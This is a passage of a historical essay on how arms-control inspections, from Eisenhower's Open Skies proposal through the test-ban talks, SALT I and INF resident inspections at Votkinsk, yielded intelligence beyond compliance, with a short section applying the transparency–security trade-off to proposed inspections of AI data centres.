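# Arms Control and AI Inspections as Openings for Espionage

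## What inspections reveal beyond compliance

States that sign an arms control agreement usually want to check that the other side is keeping it, often by sending inspectors. An inspector who visits a missile base to count missiles may also see which roads can carry a heavy truck, where the guards stand and whose names are on the office doors. The treaty limits none of these things, but a war planner or a recruiter of spies might value this information more than the missile count.

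The host is the state or company being inspected, and the inspecting side is whoever inspects it. Compliance information is what the inspecting side needs to judge whether the host is keeping the agreement (here, the number of missiles). Collateral information is anything else the visit reveals, whether or not anyone wanted it. Collateral collection is the deliberate use of the visit to gather that information. An observer can find it very hard to tell a purposeful look at the guard post from an idle one.

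Inspections almost inevitably reveal some information unrelated to compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study of aerial inspection for the US Congress, calls this collateral information a "generally unavoidable byproduct" of such flights. A crew looking for a missile silo may photograph hundreds of square miles for every hundred square feet of silo. Much of this collection breaks no rules, and the study distinguishes it from cheating, such as hiding an extra sensor on board or flying below the agreed altitude for a sharper picture.

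The agency could think of only two ways to eliminate the problem. The parties could agree to let each other collect anything their sensors pick up, or they could control the crew, the aircraft and the data so tightly that no irrelevant information gets out. It expected negotiators to reject both and seek a compromise, giving up some secrets for some reassurance. Political scientists call this the transparency–security trade-off, in which access good enough to prove compliance may also give the inspecting side a military or political advantage.

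The trade-off between reassurance and security depends on how much detail an inspection reveals. Knowing roughly how many troops a neighbour has and how ready they are can be reassuring, but the agency pointed out that knowing how one of its weapons is designed adds very little reassurance and may show an enemy how to defeat the weapon.

### The channels, and what satellites already show

The least intrusive channel is a declaration, a formal statement by a state of what it has and where. When both sides make declarations, this is called a data exchange. A brochure from the US On-Site Inspection Agency describes lists of weapons, equipment, buildings and sites, often thousands of items long, which the agency's teams then checked in person. An adversary could use such a list to choose targets for attack, sabotage or recruitment.

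The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allowed overflights, in which members flew unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over one another's territory. On-site inspections are short visits, sometimes with simple tools. The brochure shows inspectors with scales, measuring tapes, a rod and a camera. Resident inspectors stay much longer. In Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*, Scott Ritter, who was in the American advance party, recalls how a team of 30 set up outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left the gates, which is known as portal monitoring. The team was there under the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy two classes of missile. States also run shared tests, in which both sides take measurements together, and hold official talks.

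Governments can also monitor their rivals without being granted access, using their own satellites, signals interception and other tools, known as national technical means. The US and the Soviet Union long relied on these to verify limits on strategic weapons. According to Shearer (1985), in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, the two countries concluded their 1972 SALT I agreement only after Washington dropped its demand for on-site inspection.

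Inspectors can measure the radiation from a warhead at close range or look inside a closed factory, which satellites cannot do. But how much a host loses depends on what the inspecting country can already learn from satellites. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) made this point about flights over the United States. Russia already had imaging satellites, so it might learn something new from only some of the aircraft's sensors. A country with no satellites could buy copies of the Russian data and learn a lot more.

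### Five ways a channel yields intelligence

A state can send intelligence officers as inspectors. The Senate committee expected Russian crews on Open Skies flights to come largely from the air force and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. American inspectors had similar backgrounds. Ritter was a Marine intelligence officer, and he writes that his colleagues at the new inspection agency had served on submarines, at listening posts and in embassies. Several came from a liaison mission in East Germany whose unstated job was to spy on Soviet forces there. Harahan, the agency's historian, describes the staff in more neutral terms in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, as military attachés, foreign area officers and weapons specialists.

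It would be a mistake to read too much into these careers, because the agency needed people who spoke Russian and knew the Soviet military, and in 1988 intelligence work was the obvious place to find them. Ritter got his posting because the Marine Corps had looked for a major fluent in Russian, then a captain, and found neither.

Even an inspector with no such background answers questions after returning home. Because this breaks no rules, it is probably the hardest route to close. Supporters of inspection are open about it. In Defense One (2020), people with experience of the US–Russian system described teams "fully supported by national intelligence resources" and said visits had taught them the other side's quirks, strengths and weaknesses. They saw this as an argument for inspections, and they may be right, since a government that understands its rival is less likely to misread it.

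Equipment that visitors bring or leave behind can also be used to spy. A camera installed to watch a door could also contain a microphone. On Open Skies flights, the worry was that a concealed receiver could pick up radio signals. US officials assured the Senate committee that expert teams would search every aircraft, and the committee accepted this but added that nobody could be absolutely certain. In Iraq, American intelligence hid antennas under cover of UN inspections. A critic quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy said that several journalists confirmed the espionage in early 1999.

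Diplomatic visits carry the same risk. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *Intelligence Threat Handbook*, a US government guide to protecting secrets, describes how American agents caught a Russian diplomat, Stanislav Gusev, in December 1999 parking an embassy car where he could monitor a listening device inside the State Department. A search found a battery-powered transmitter in the chair rail of a conference room, on the same corridor as the secretary of state's meeting area. Investigators concluded that Russian diplomats might have had access to the room, because the department had given them badges that let them walk around unescorted. It is not entirely clear who planted the device, or on which visit.

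Records can also reach a third state. Under the Open Skies treaty, any member could buy the raw data from any flight. The treaty barred members from passing data to outsiders, but the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program's *Open Skies Pamphlet* (1995), which the Pentagon wrote for American factories and laboratories, warned that outsiders might get it anyway. Such sharing often has a legitimate purpose. When inspectors in Iraq found equipment with both civilian and military uses, they routinely asked the supplier country about it. The Institute for Science and International Security argued that this was not spying and that banning it would weaken the inspections. That seems fair, although a host cannot know where its records go after the supplier has answered.

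Finally, analysts can combine harmless-looking data with other sources. The Pentagon pamphlet lists what an overflight might show about an ordinary plant: new construction, power sources, ventilation, guard arrangements, shipping containers, and how heavily staff use the car park. Together, these details help fill in what the pamphlet calls an "intelligence mosaic". The Office of Technology Assessment worked through a similar case, in which an analyst measures the volume of a weapons factory from aerial photographs, considers its visible supplies and storage, and estimates how many weapons it could build. If the estimate far exceeds the declared number, the inspecting side has reason to look for hidden weapons. The agency proposed this as a way to support a treaty, and it is a sensible one, but the same calculation would also help someone decide which factory to bomb.

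### Hosts collect too

Inspections also reveal information about the inspecting side. An inspector's questions show what his government suspects, and his instruments show what it can detect. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that host-country escorts on an inspection flight would be watching the inspector work, and could learn what he found important and improve their concealment accordingly. According to the chief US negotiator, NATO had the same concern at the start of the Open Skies talks, and wanted to keep its pictures from the Warsaw Pact countries because they would show those countries how visible their own forces were.

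Hosts can also try to recruit the inspectors. Ritter writes that American planners thought most INF visits were too short for the Soviets to recruit anyone, but they worried about people living at Votkinsk for long stretches and assigned counterintelligence officers there to detect and block Soviet spying. Counterintelligence officers also helped receive Soviet teams in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*.

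Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq before the 2003 war, assumed the Iraqis would bug him. He told MacAskill, in *Blix I was a target too*, that he was upset by the suspicion that the Americans were bugging him too.

### Who employs the inspector

Under some treaties the parties inspect each other, while others rely on an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the other party about 95 percent of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9 percent of the time. In multilateral treaties the institutional share was 47.4 percent. With only 99 mechanisms, reclassifying a few would change these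 figures, but it would be unlikely to eliminate the roughly tenfold gap.

On paper, an international inspector does not report to a rival's defence ministry. *Seeking the Truth* (Powell, 2004) reported that Blix wanted "only one-way traffic", in which intelligence agencies could tell inspectors where to look but would get nothing in return. Whether such a rule holds depends a lot on who pays the inspectors. In a 2001 United Nations interview, a member of the UN commission that searched for Iraq's weapons in the 1990s said that governments had supplied its professional staff and paid their salaries. UN funds covered only support staff, such as accountants and secretaries.

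In the Uppsala data, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate of inspectors sent by a treaty partner. A host that prefers an international body may therefore see fewer foreign officers on its territory but more foreign equipment.

### The minimum on AI

AI companies build their largest models by running enormous calculations on specialised chips in data centres. "Compute" can mean either the chips or the amount of calculation. A training run is a single large calculation that produces a model. The model weights are the learned numbers that make it up. An evaluation tests what the finished model can do or how it behaves.

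No treaty lets one state inspect another's AI development, but researchers have drafted quite detailed plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses cameras in data centres to show that nobody has tampered with the chips or removed them, and checks of building designs for hidden rooms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have states use national technical means and not interfere with each other's, in wording taken from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. According to the draft's commentary, the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty contains similar language. The test ban is multilateral, so this is hard to reconcile with the Uppsala finding that every such non-interference clause in its data belongs to a bilateral treaty.

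Plans for AI inspections face the same trade-off as arms control, because the access inspectors need to verify compliance can also expose secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters of chips and taking care to protect trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where inspectors might learn things unrelated to AI.

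Two features of AI could make the trade-off between verification and secrecy worse than it was for missiles. First, the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, has no civilian use. An inspector may therefore have to find out what a training run is for, which its owner often wants to hide. Second, model weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model, whereas an inspector who sees a missile cannot take it away.

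### Three questions for each case

Accusations of spying through inspections are common, and they combine questions that need separate answers. One is whether anyone documented the collection. A recovered transmitter or an official admission counts as documentation, but an inspector's old job in military intelligence does not, nor does the fact that a camera could have recorded something.

The harm from information collected during an inspection depends partly on what other states already knew. If a satellite photographed a site last year, an inspector's picture of the same thing does the host little further harm. The harm also depends largely on how the information is used. According to Powell's account, Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors would pass their findings on Iraq's conventional weapons to foreign intelligence agencies, which could then target those weapons. A government expecting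 air strikes would lose far more from this than from an embarrassing photograph.

A host government's public complaints about spying are weak evidence that its fear is sincere rather than a pretext for keeping inspectors out, since a government with something to hide will complain whether or not it believes in the spies. Internal papers are better evidence. A declassified study from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, considered what inspectors might learn at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California under the START treaty on strategic weapons. The study treated the intelligence threat as serious, warned against overreacting to brief visits, and advised the agency to keep as low a profile as possible. The NRO was planning for inspections that Washington was trying to bring about, so it had no reason to invent a danger.

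## Open Skies and the test-ban inspections, 1955–1972

The Soviet Union was accusing the United States of using inspections to spy long before START. The best-known dispute began on 21 July 1955, at a Geneva summit of the American, Soviet, British and French leaders. In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) proposed to the Soviet delegates that the two countries give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph whatever they liked and take the pictures home to study. He presented the plan, which soon became known as Open Skies, as protection against surprise attack and a first step towards disarmament. He also admitted that the United States knew of no inspection method that could make certain a country had given up its nuclear weapons.

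Open Skies would have let each side check that the other was not preparing to attack, without limiting any weapons. Under a missile treaty, compliance information is a count of missiles, and the host can at least argue that inspectors have no right to the rest. But almost any military fact bears on whether a country is preparing to attack, from the bombers on a runway to the fuel in a depot, so a Soviet host would have had few grounds for asking to withhold information as collateral.

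Five weeks later the United States gave a UN disarmament subcommittee an outline of the plan. Whitmore's 1958 talk to American aerial-mapping specialists, *The Role of Photogrammetry in an "Open Skies" Program*, described its three phases. In the disclosure phase, the governments would exchange blueprints in stages, beginning with the less sensitive data. In the inspection phase, each would fly its own aircraft over the other's territory with a liaison officer from the host country aboard, while ground observers at key points checked the blueprints. In the evaluation phase, photo-interpreters and data analysts would search the results for signs of mobilisation or attack. Obstruction, such as a late blueprint or a cancelled flight, could also be a warning.

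According to Boulden (1990), in *Open Skies*, the blueprints alone would have disclosed the strength, command structure and location of all major land, sea and air forces, including reserves and paramilitaries, under the American outline. They would also have included a complete list of military plants and installations, with their locations. An attacker could have used that list to choose targets.

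### What the Soviet leaders objected to

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, was chairing the session and promised to study the idea. But at the buffet afterwards, the reaction of Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, was "100 percent negative", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). He said the plan would do nothing for disarmament or security, and would only let the two countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had.

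Eisenhower later gave two other accounts. A week after the summit he described the buffet to the National Security Council, his senior advisers on defence and foreign policy. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records his recollection that Khrushchev called the plan impractical and mainly propaganda, and asked him to accept a Soviet inspection plan instead. Eisenhower offered to take the Soviet plan if Khrushchev took his, and Khrushchev "ran out". The next day Khrushchev complained about people who make proposals they know others will reject. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal."

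That account does not mention spying. In his 1963 memoirs, which Boulden quotes, Eisenhower writes that Khrushchev stubbornly called the idea a "bald espionage plot". The buffet memorandum is probably the best evidence of the three. In it, Khrushchev makes a narrower point than in the memoirs, about what intelligence services would gain from the plan, and he makes no claim about why Washington had proposed it.

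Khrushchev preferred the inspection plan of 10 May 1955, which would have put observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of an army gathering. Observers at fixed posts see mainly the passing traffic, so the host reveals relatively little. Eisenhower thought the plan would need too many inspectors, and he concluded from Khrushchev's defence of it that the Russians were preoccupied with land war. The Americans worried more about a sudden nuclear strike from the air, and each government had designed its inspections to detect the attack it feared.

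Over the following months Soviet officials raised several objections. In early August Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that photography would not work because both countries were so large that one could hide anything. On 19 September he wrote to Eisenhower that he had no objection in principle to exchanging military information, but that all states should submit it to an international body. He also complained that the plan left out forces and bases in other countries. This complaint is hard to reconcile with his August speech, since there would be little reason to photograph more territory if photographs could not find anything. The United States nevertheless offered to include overseas bases, and it had already added ground posts borrowed from the Soviet plan.

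On 10 November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told his Western counterparts that the flights would give a foreign state information it might use for a surprise attack, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*. But he also said that Moscow would look favourably on aerial photography in the "concluding stage" of an agreement to reduce armaments and prohibit atomic weapons. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, found this mildly encouraging. He told Eisenhower in the *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* that the Soviets had never before accepted aerial inspection on any terms.

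Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) was more sceptical. It argued that Molotov knew his final stage would never arrive, because both governments had admitted that nobody could enforce a ban on atomic weapons. That is probably right about his tactics, but his condition still contains a serious argument, since a photograph of a bomber base helps an attacker only while the bombers are there. The Soviet government made the same point to the UN General Assembly in 1959, when it warned that inspectors' information might damage a country's security as long as disarmament was incomplete.

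Moscow offered to allow some overflights. Papers Past's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks*, a newspaper report from November 1956, describes a Soviet offer of aerial photography up to 500 miles on either side of the East–West border in Europe. In April 1957, according to Whitmore, the Soviets offered to open about a third of their territory in return for access to Alaska and the United States west of the Mississippi. The Soviet area was in the east, far from most of the country's industry.

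Washington also tried to design a version that would expose less. In 1956 it proposed a trial zone of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles with no sensitive military installations. Andrei Gromyko objected for the Soviet side that this was still control without disarmament. In August 1957 the Western powers proposed several alternative zones, from a modest experiment to the inspection of everything, and the Soviet delegation rejected them all. Both governments seem to have been working out which parts of their countries they could safely show, but they never agreed on which areas each would open.

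### Who would have learned more

The CIA had studied this question before Geneva, in a top-secret 1951 estimate titled *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*. Its analysts imagined the two countries counting and checking each other's forces in phases. They believed the Soviet Union already knew far more about the United States than the United States knew about it, so the early phases could bring Washington the more valuable information. But the danger that Moscow would gain more would grow as the phases moved on to sensitive matters.

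The analysts recommended releasing the least sensitive information first and carrying out each step in both countries at the same time. They advised excluding research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons. Inspectors should mostly count things and avoid examining technical specifications. This is an early form of managed access, or inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The analysts accepted that the limits would also reduce the intelligence the United States could collect.

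They expected inspection to overlap with spying, with both sides picking up "collateral" information about the economy, the quality of weapons, training and maintenance. They thought the United States would gain more of it because Soviet society was so closed. But they were certain that the Soviet Union would try to exploit any inspection system, and doubted that the United States could secure its advantage in practice.

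Eisenhower's staff may not have used this estimate, but their plan closely resembles it. The 1955 outline also began with less sensitive data and had both sides deliver similar information simultaneously. When Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, told the National Security Council that the exchange should not cover nuclear weapon designs, the president replied that of course it did not. Whatever its purpose, the American proposal began with the kind of exchange the CIA had expected to benefit the United States most, and left out some of the secrets the CIA most wanted to protect.

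American writers conceded at the time that Open Skies "would not be an equal bargain", as the Air & Space Forces Magazine article put it. Anyone could photograph 99 percent of the United States from a hired private plane, but Soviet defences shot down reconnaissance aircraft that flew far beyond the frontier, and American camera balloons drifted with the wind.

The FBI report *Soviet-Bloc Intelligence Activities* describes how Soviet officials used this openness. Two of them bought fifteen aerial photographs of Minneapolis and St Paul in October 1953, and three others ordered $80 worth of photographs of the Los Angeles area in May 1954. That same month an assistant air attaché, Leonid Pivnev, offered a Washington photographer $700 to rent a plane and photograph New York from a specified height, and the United States expelled him. In January 1955 the United States restricted such purchases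 to match the restrictions on Americans in Russia. A month later a Soviet official in Mexico began negotiating with a resident of the American west coast for pictures of 45 cities, 19 of them near bases of the US nuclear bomber force.

The FBI wrote its account in 1960 to answer Soviet outrage over an American spy plane, so it had a motive to make the Soviets look bad. Still, the account gives specific names, dates and sums, and some of the photographs were on open sale. This evidence suggests that Open Skies would have given Moscow much less new information than it would have given Washington. It would probably have given Moscow some, though, because Soviet officers met sources at night in a suburban car park to get pictures, which suggests they needed them.

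In his talk, Whitmore calculated that one jet could cover about 50,000 square miles a day, and so the entire Soviet Union in some 170 aircraft-days. This refutes Bulganin's claim that the country was too big to photograph. The photographs would have a scale of 1:94,000, so a millimetre of film would cover 94 metres of ground, which is enough detail to find airfields, railways and construction sites. Aircraft would then return for close photographs at 1:5,000 or 1:10,000, from which specialists could estimate the capacity of an oil refinery or see how engineers had built a missile site.

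Whitmore took his examples of what photographs could do from the Second World War. British photographs had led to the destruction of German V-bomb launching sites. In 1944 American geologists had studied Navy pictures of the Mariana Islands. Japan had released almost nothing about the islands for years, but the geologists predicted where underground installations were most likely to be and where an attacking force could land most safely. Whitmore was promoting his profession, but a Soviet general could have cited both examples in support of Molotov.

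The flights would also have shown how weak the Soviet Union was. Jones (2014) writes in *Open Skies* that the Soviets refused largely because they feared exposing this weakness. In 1955 the Soviet Union had few bombers that could reach the United States, and it benefited when Americans overestimated the number. Managed access cannot protect a secret like that, because the bomber count an inspector needs to check compliance is also what the host wants to hide.

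The United States was meanwhile preparing to take the pictures without permission. In late 1954 Eisenhower had approved the U-2, a spy plane built to fly above Soviet air defences, and it was days from its first flight when he spoke at Geneva. U-2s flew over the Soviet Union from July 1956 until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960. The flights show that Washington wanted pictures of Soviet territory badly enough to break Soviet law and risk a crisis. They do not show that Open Skies was a cover for espionage, since a government that expects to get its photographs secretly has, if anything, less need for a treaty.

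Eisenhower hardly disputed that his plan would produce intelligence. When Bulganin objected on that ground in 1956, Eisenhower replied in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1956) that the purpose was to show that neither country was preparing a massive attack. "Surely that kind of intelligence is desirable and necessary," he wrote. Khrushchev's remark at the buffet fairly described what the plan would do, and American analysts had privately said much the same. But calling the plan a plot is a claim about motive, for which the evidence is much more mixed.

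### Whether Washington wanted a yes

The Americans probably expected the Soviets to refuse. The idea came from a meeting of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, organised at the Quantico marine base in June 1955. According to Boulden, the group believed that the American military lead might shrink over the next five years. It wanted a proposal that would test whether the Soviets were serious about disarmament. If they failed the test, the United States could begin a major spending programme to keep its lead. Dulles hesitated at first, but came to support the plan because it offered "drama and substance" at no risk to the United States.

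The secrecy around the proposal suggests the same thing. Eisenhower and his advisers agreed to keep it from the British, the French and most of their own delegation, though they hinted that something might be coming, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*. There was also a precedent. According to the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, Washington proposed limiting each large army to between 1 and 1.5 million men in 1952, confident that the Communists would never agree. When the Soviets did agree in May 1955, the Americans had to back away from their own figure.

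The National Security Council minutes are the best evidence on the other side, because the speakers had no foreign audience to impress. Dulles urged his colleagues not to follow up the plan "as if it were a propaganda stunt". He wanted to send Moscow a detailed note, which Stassen's staff were already drafting, and to hold off criticising the Soviets for at least a month. Eisenhower suggested accepting some of the Soviet inspection proposals if that would help. Senator Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" reconnaissance, but Dulles's answer was that the flights might need relatively few aircraft.

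Stassen later set up eight task forces to design a complete inspection system, one of them under General James Doolittle to plan the flights. That much work suggests the proposal was serious. Eisenhower would probably have accepted Soviet agreement, though some of his advisers supported the plan because a refusal would also be useful. Jones calls the outcome a valuable propaganda victory, which let American diplomats contrast their country's openness with Soviet secrecy.

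The magazine argued that the victory also weakened Washington's bargaining position, because making so much of Open Skies had shown Moscow how badly the United States wanted aerial inspection. The Soviets then held out for troop cuts that would have forced the United States to abandon or severely understaff its overseas bases. Open Skies made little further progress until governments revived it in 1989, which led to the 1992 treaty.

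### Counting inspections for a test ban

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Aircraft can collect radioactive debris far from a test in the atmosphere, but the debris from an underground test can stay trapped in the rock. The main evidence that escapes is then a shock wave, which seismometers record just as they record an earthquake.

Seismologists had a promising way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction. In a typical earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement is a push at some stations and a pull at others. But when the signal is weak, background noise hides that first movement. American underground tests in late 1958 produced weaker signals than experts had assumed, which greatly increased the number of small earthquakes that might be mistaken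 for explosions. American physicists then showed that a country could muffle a secret test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The surest way to prove that a small event was a test was to visit the site and drill for radioactive debris.

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* covers a June 1959 meeting of senior American officials about how many inspections to allow. James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought 100 a year would give a high probability of catching any violation. He thought fewer might be enough, but considered 25 too few to accept. John McCone, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, said 100 would cover every event above five kilotons, roughly a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and about 5 percent of smaller events.

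Thomas Gates, a senior Pentagon official, had said earlier in the secret meeting that the right to inspect Soviet sites would have "substantial intelligence value in itself", and nobody appears to have disagreed. His remark is some of the best evidence that the Soviet complaint had a basis, although he was describing a side benefit, not proposing to collect anything in particular.

Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, wanted intelligence to guide the inspections. A secret test would involve many Soviet workers, any of whom might talk, and digging was easy to spot. His agency could use such clues to choose which tremors to investigate. Dulles said this would protect his sources only if the Americans could make the selection themselves. That condition was reasonable, but it meant that an inspection team could go to a remote site without explaining why. The host could not tell whether the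 team suspected a nuclear test or wanted to look at something else nearby.

Without spying to help them choose which events to inspect, inspectors with a small quota of visits would probably have missed a secret test. Suppose that seismometers left 70 events on Soviet territory unexplained in a year, and that one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would find it 4 percent of the time with three visits and 10 percent with seven. If five of the 70 were secret tests, their chance of catching at least one would be about 20 percent with three visits and 42 percent with seven. If intelligence narrowed the list to ten events, including a single test, inspectors would find it 30 percent of the time with three visits and 70 percent with seven.

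By late 1962 the United States had reduced its demand to eight or ten inspections a year. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering two or three. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be enough, but Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. In February 1963 the Americans lowered their demand to seven. Khrushchev stayed at three, and told a visiting American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept even three only because he thought it would secure a treaty. He later withdrew the offer.

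The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban when they were only four visits a year apart, but they had also not settled how large an area inspectors could search or how they would travel. These details could matter more to a host than the number of visits. Kamchatka, one of the most earthquake-prone parts of the Soviet Union, also had a submarine base and the range where test missiles landed. A top-secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963 concluded that Moscow's main worry about inspection was military, because access might give the Americans more targets and improve their ability to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. According to the paper, Soviet leaders also disliked having any authority on their territory that they did not control.

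The Americans had less to fear from hosting inspectors, because so little of what they did was secret. They worried mainly that inspectors would miss a Soviet test programme, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty with fewer visits. Both governments were weighing the transparency–security trade-off, but the Soviets were more concerned about what inspectors might see in their country.

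In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a test ban that left out underground tests, and the three governments signed a treaty in Moscow on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the others' tests from outside their borders. Underground tests remained legal as long as the debris stayed within the country's borders. The Soviet Union continued them until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

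### Satellites as the way round

By then both countries had a way to photograph each other without asking. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and it crossed the United States without permission. American officials saw an advantage in not complaining, because the Soviet Union would then find it harder to object when American satellites crossed its territory. The CIA archive holds a draft presidential letter to the Soviet leadership, from about December 1957, which states that the United States did not intend to protest against such flights, even if the satellites observed the ground "as in aerial inspection".

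Moscow at first objected to satellite reconnaissance. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, quotes a Soviet writer on international law who declared in 1960 that collecting intelligence from satellites was unlawful. The United States recovered its first satellite photographs that August. Yet in July 1963 Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that satellites replace on-site inspection in checking a test ban. The most likely explanation is that the Soviet Union had begun operating its own photographic satellites in 1962 and would have lost from a rule against them. Khrushchev's suggestion would not have solved the problem of detecting underground tests, since satellite photographs cannot show whether a tremor came from a small explosion or an earthquake.

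In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both countries' missiles and bombers, with inspections to check compliance. American officials thought they could not verify the freeze without inspectors, but they worried privately that inspectors looking at re-entry vehicles, the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere, might learn sensitive details of American designs. The two countries never agreed to the freeze, and political scientists have since used the proposal to explain why some arms deals fail.

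As satellites improved, the Americans gradually stopped insisting on inspectors. According to Perry, some US arms control specialists argued as early as 1965 that they could verify limits on missile launchers without visiting the Soviet Union. Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, said publicly in October 1967 that the United States could rely on its "own unilateral capability". After July 1968 Washington was privately willing to do without close inspection, though it officially kept asking for inspections until 1970, when Moscow ruled them out.

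The SALT I agreements of 1972, a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, gave satellite monitoring its legal protection. Both contained the same three clauses on verification. Each country would use its national technical means, which included satellites, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Neither would interfere with the other's means when they were used in that way. Neither would deliberately conceal things so as to impede verification, but existing construction and repair practices could continue. The 1963 test ban has no article on verification, although Perry traces the phrase "national technical means" to it.

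The negotiators did not define what they were protecting. In 1970 the Soviets said they would distinguish permissible "national means" from "espionage", and gave the U-2 as an example of espionage. They did not make clear whether they objected to the aircraft entering their airspace or to the detail of its pictures. If they objected to the detail, they could later have declared a satellite that took sharper pictures illegal. As Perry puts it, the American delegation "did not inquire too closely". A precise definition would have required each country to discuss what its satellites could see, which neither wanted to do.

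SALT I left the problem of collateral information unsolved, because a satellite photographs everything beneath it and a treaty partner cannot send an escort with it or cover the windows. But the two governments no longer had to bargain over collection that each was going to carry out anyway. Neither had to admit foreign officers, and satellites could not be used to interview workers or take samples.

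Agreements verified by satellite could limit only what satellites could count. SALT I restricted silos and submarine launchers because cameras could not reliably count the missiles themselves. A country that accused the other side of cheating might also have to reveal how it knew. Perry warned in 1977 that existing methods might not be good enough for newer weapons that were easier to hide. Judging what weapons could do was also harder than counting them. Perry cited American worries that the Soviet Union could quickly convert the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile, into an intercontinental one.

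## Resident inspectors at missile factories, 1987–2001

The Soviet deployment of SS-20 missiles eventually led to American inspectors being stationed at the gate of a Soviet missile factory. Harahan reports in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that the Soviet Union deployed 654 SS-20s between 1977 and 1987. Each carried three nuclear warheads and could be moved by truck. NATO responded by stationing American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983. The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned all of these weapons, along with every other American or Soviet ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

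Satellites could monitor the two countries' closure of their missile bases, but they could not show what was inside a sealed canister. The missile plant at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages (a stage is a section of a rocket with its own motor), and they left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages, and its second stage was 2.87 metres long. The SS-25 had three, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long. An inspector might have to detect that 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister to tell the two missiles apart.

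In the final stage of the INF talks, Soviet negotiators said they would keep assembling a missile "outwardly similar" to a banned one. The American side particularly insisted on posting inspectors at the factory gate, according to the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. The Soviets got the right to do the same at an American plant.

### The retreat from "anytime, anywhere"

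The United States had originally asked for much more, proposing in March 1987 inspections at "any time and place". The National Security Archive (2019), which published American and Soviet records of the talks, reports that the Soviets accepted, to the Americans' surprise. When Secretary of State George Shultz raised verification in Moscow that April, Gorbachev offered a system more extensive than the Americans were prepared to accept.

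American officials now had to consider Soviet inspectors having the same rights in the United States. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, discussed the plans with reporters in August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987). Under one plan, each country would station six teams of 100 inspectors in the other, and they could enter, on two hours' notice, any plant they suspected of making banned weapons. Carlucci said the prospect was dividing the US intelligence agencies, parts of which wanted exemptions, and that some allies also had questions.

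Time gave the notice period as 24 hours. It reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the proposal because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Some hard-liners had liked the demand because they expected it to make the Soviets reject a treaty. Some of Eisenhower's advisers had likewise expected to benefit from a Soviet refusal of Open Skies.

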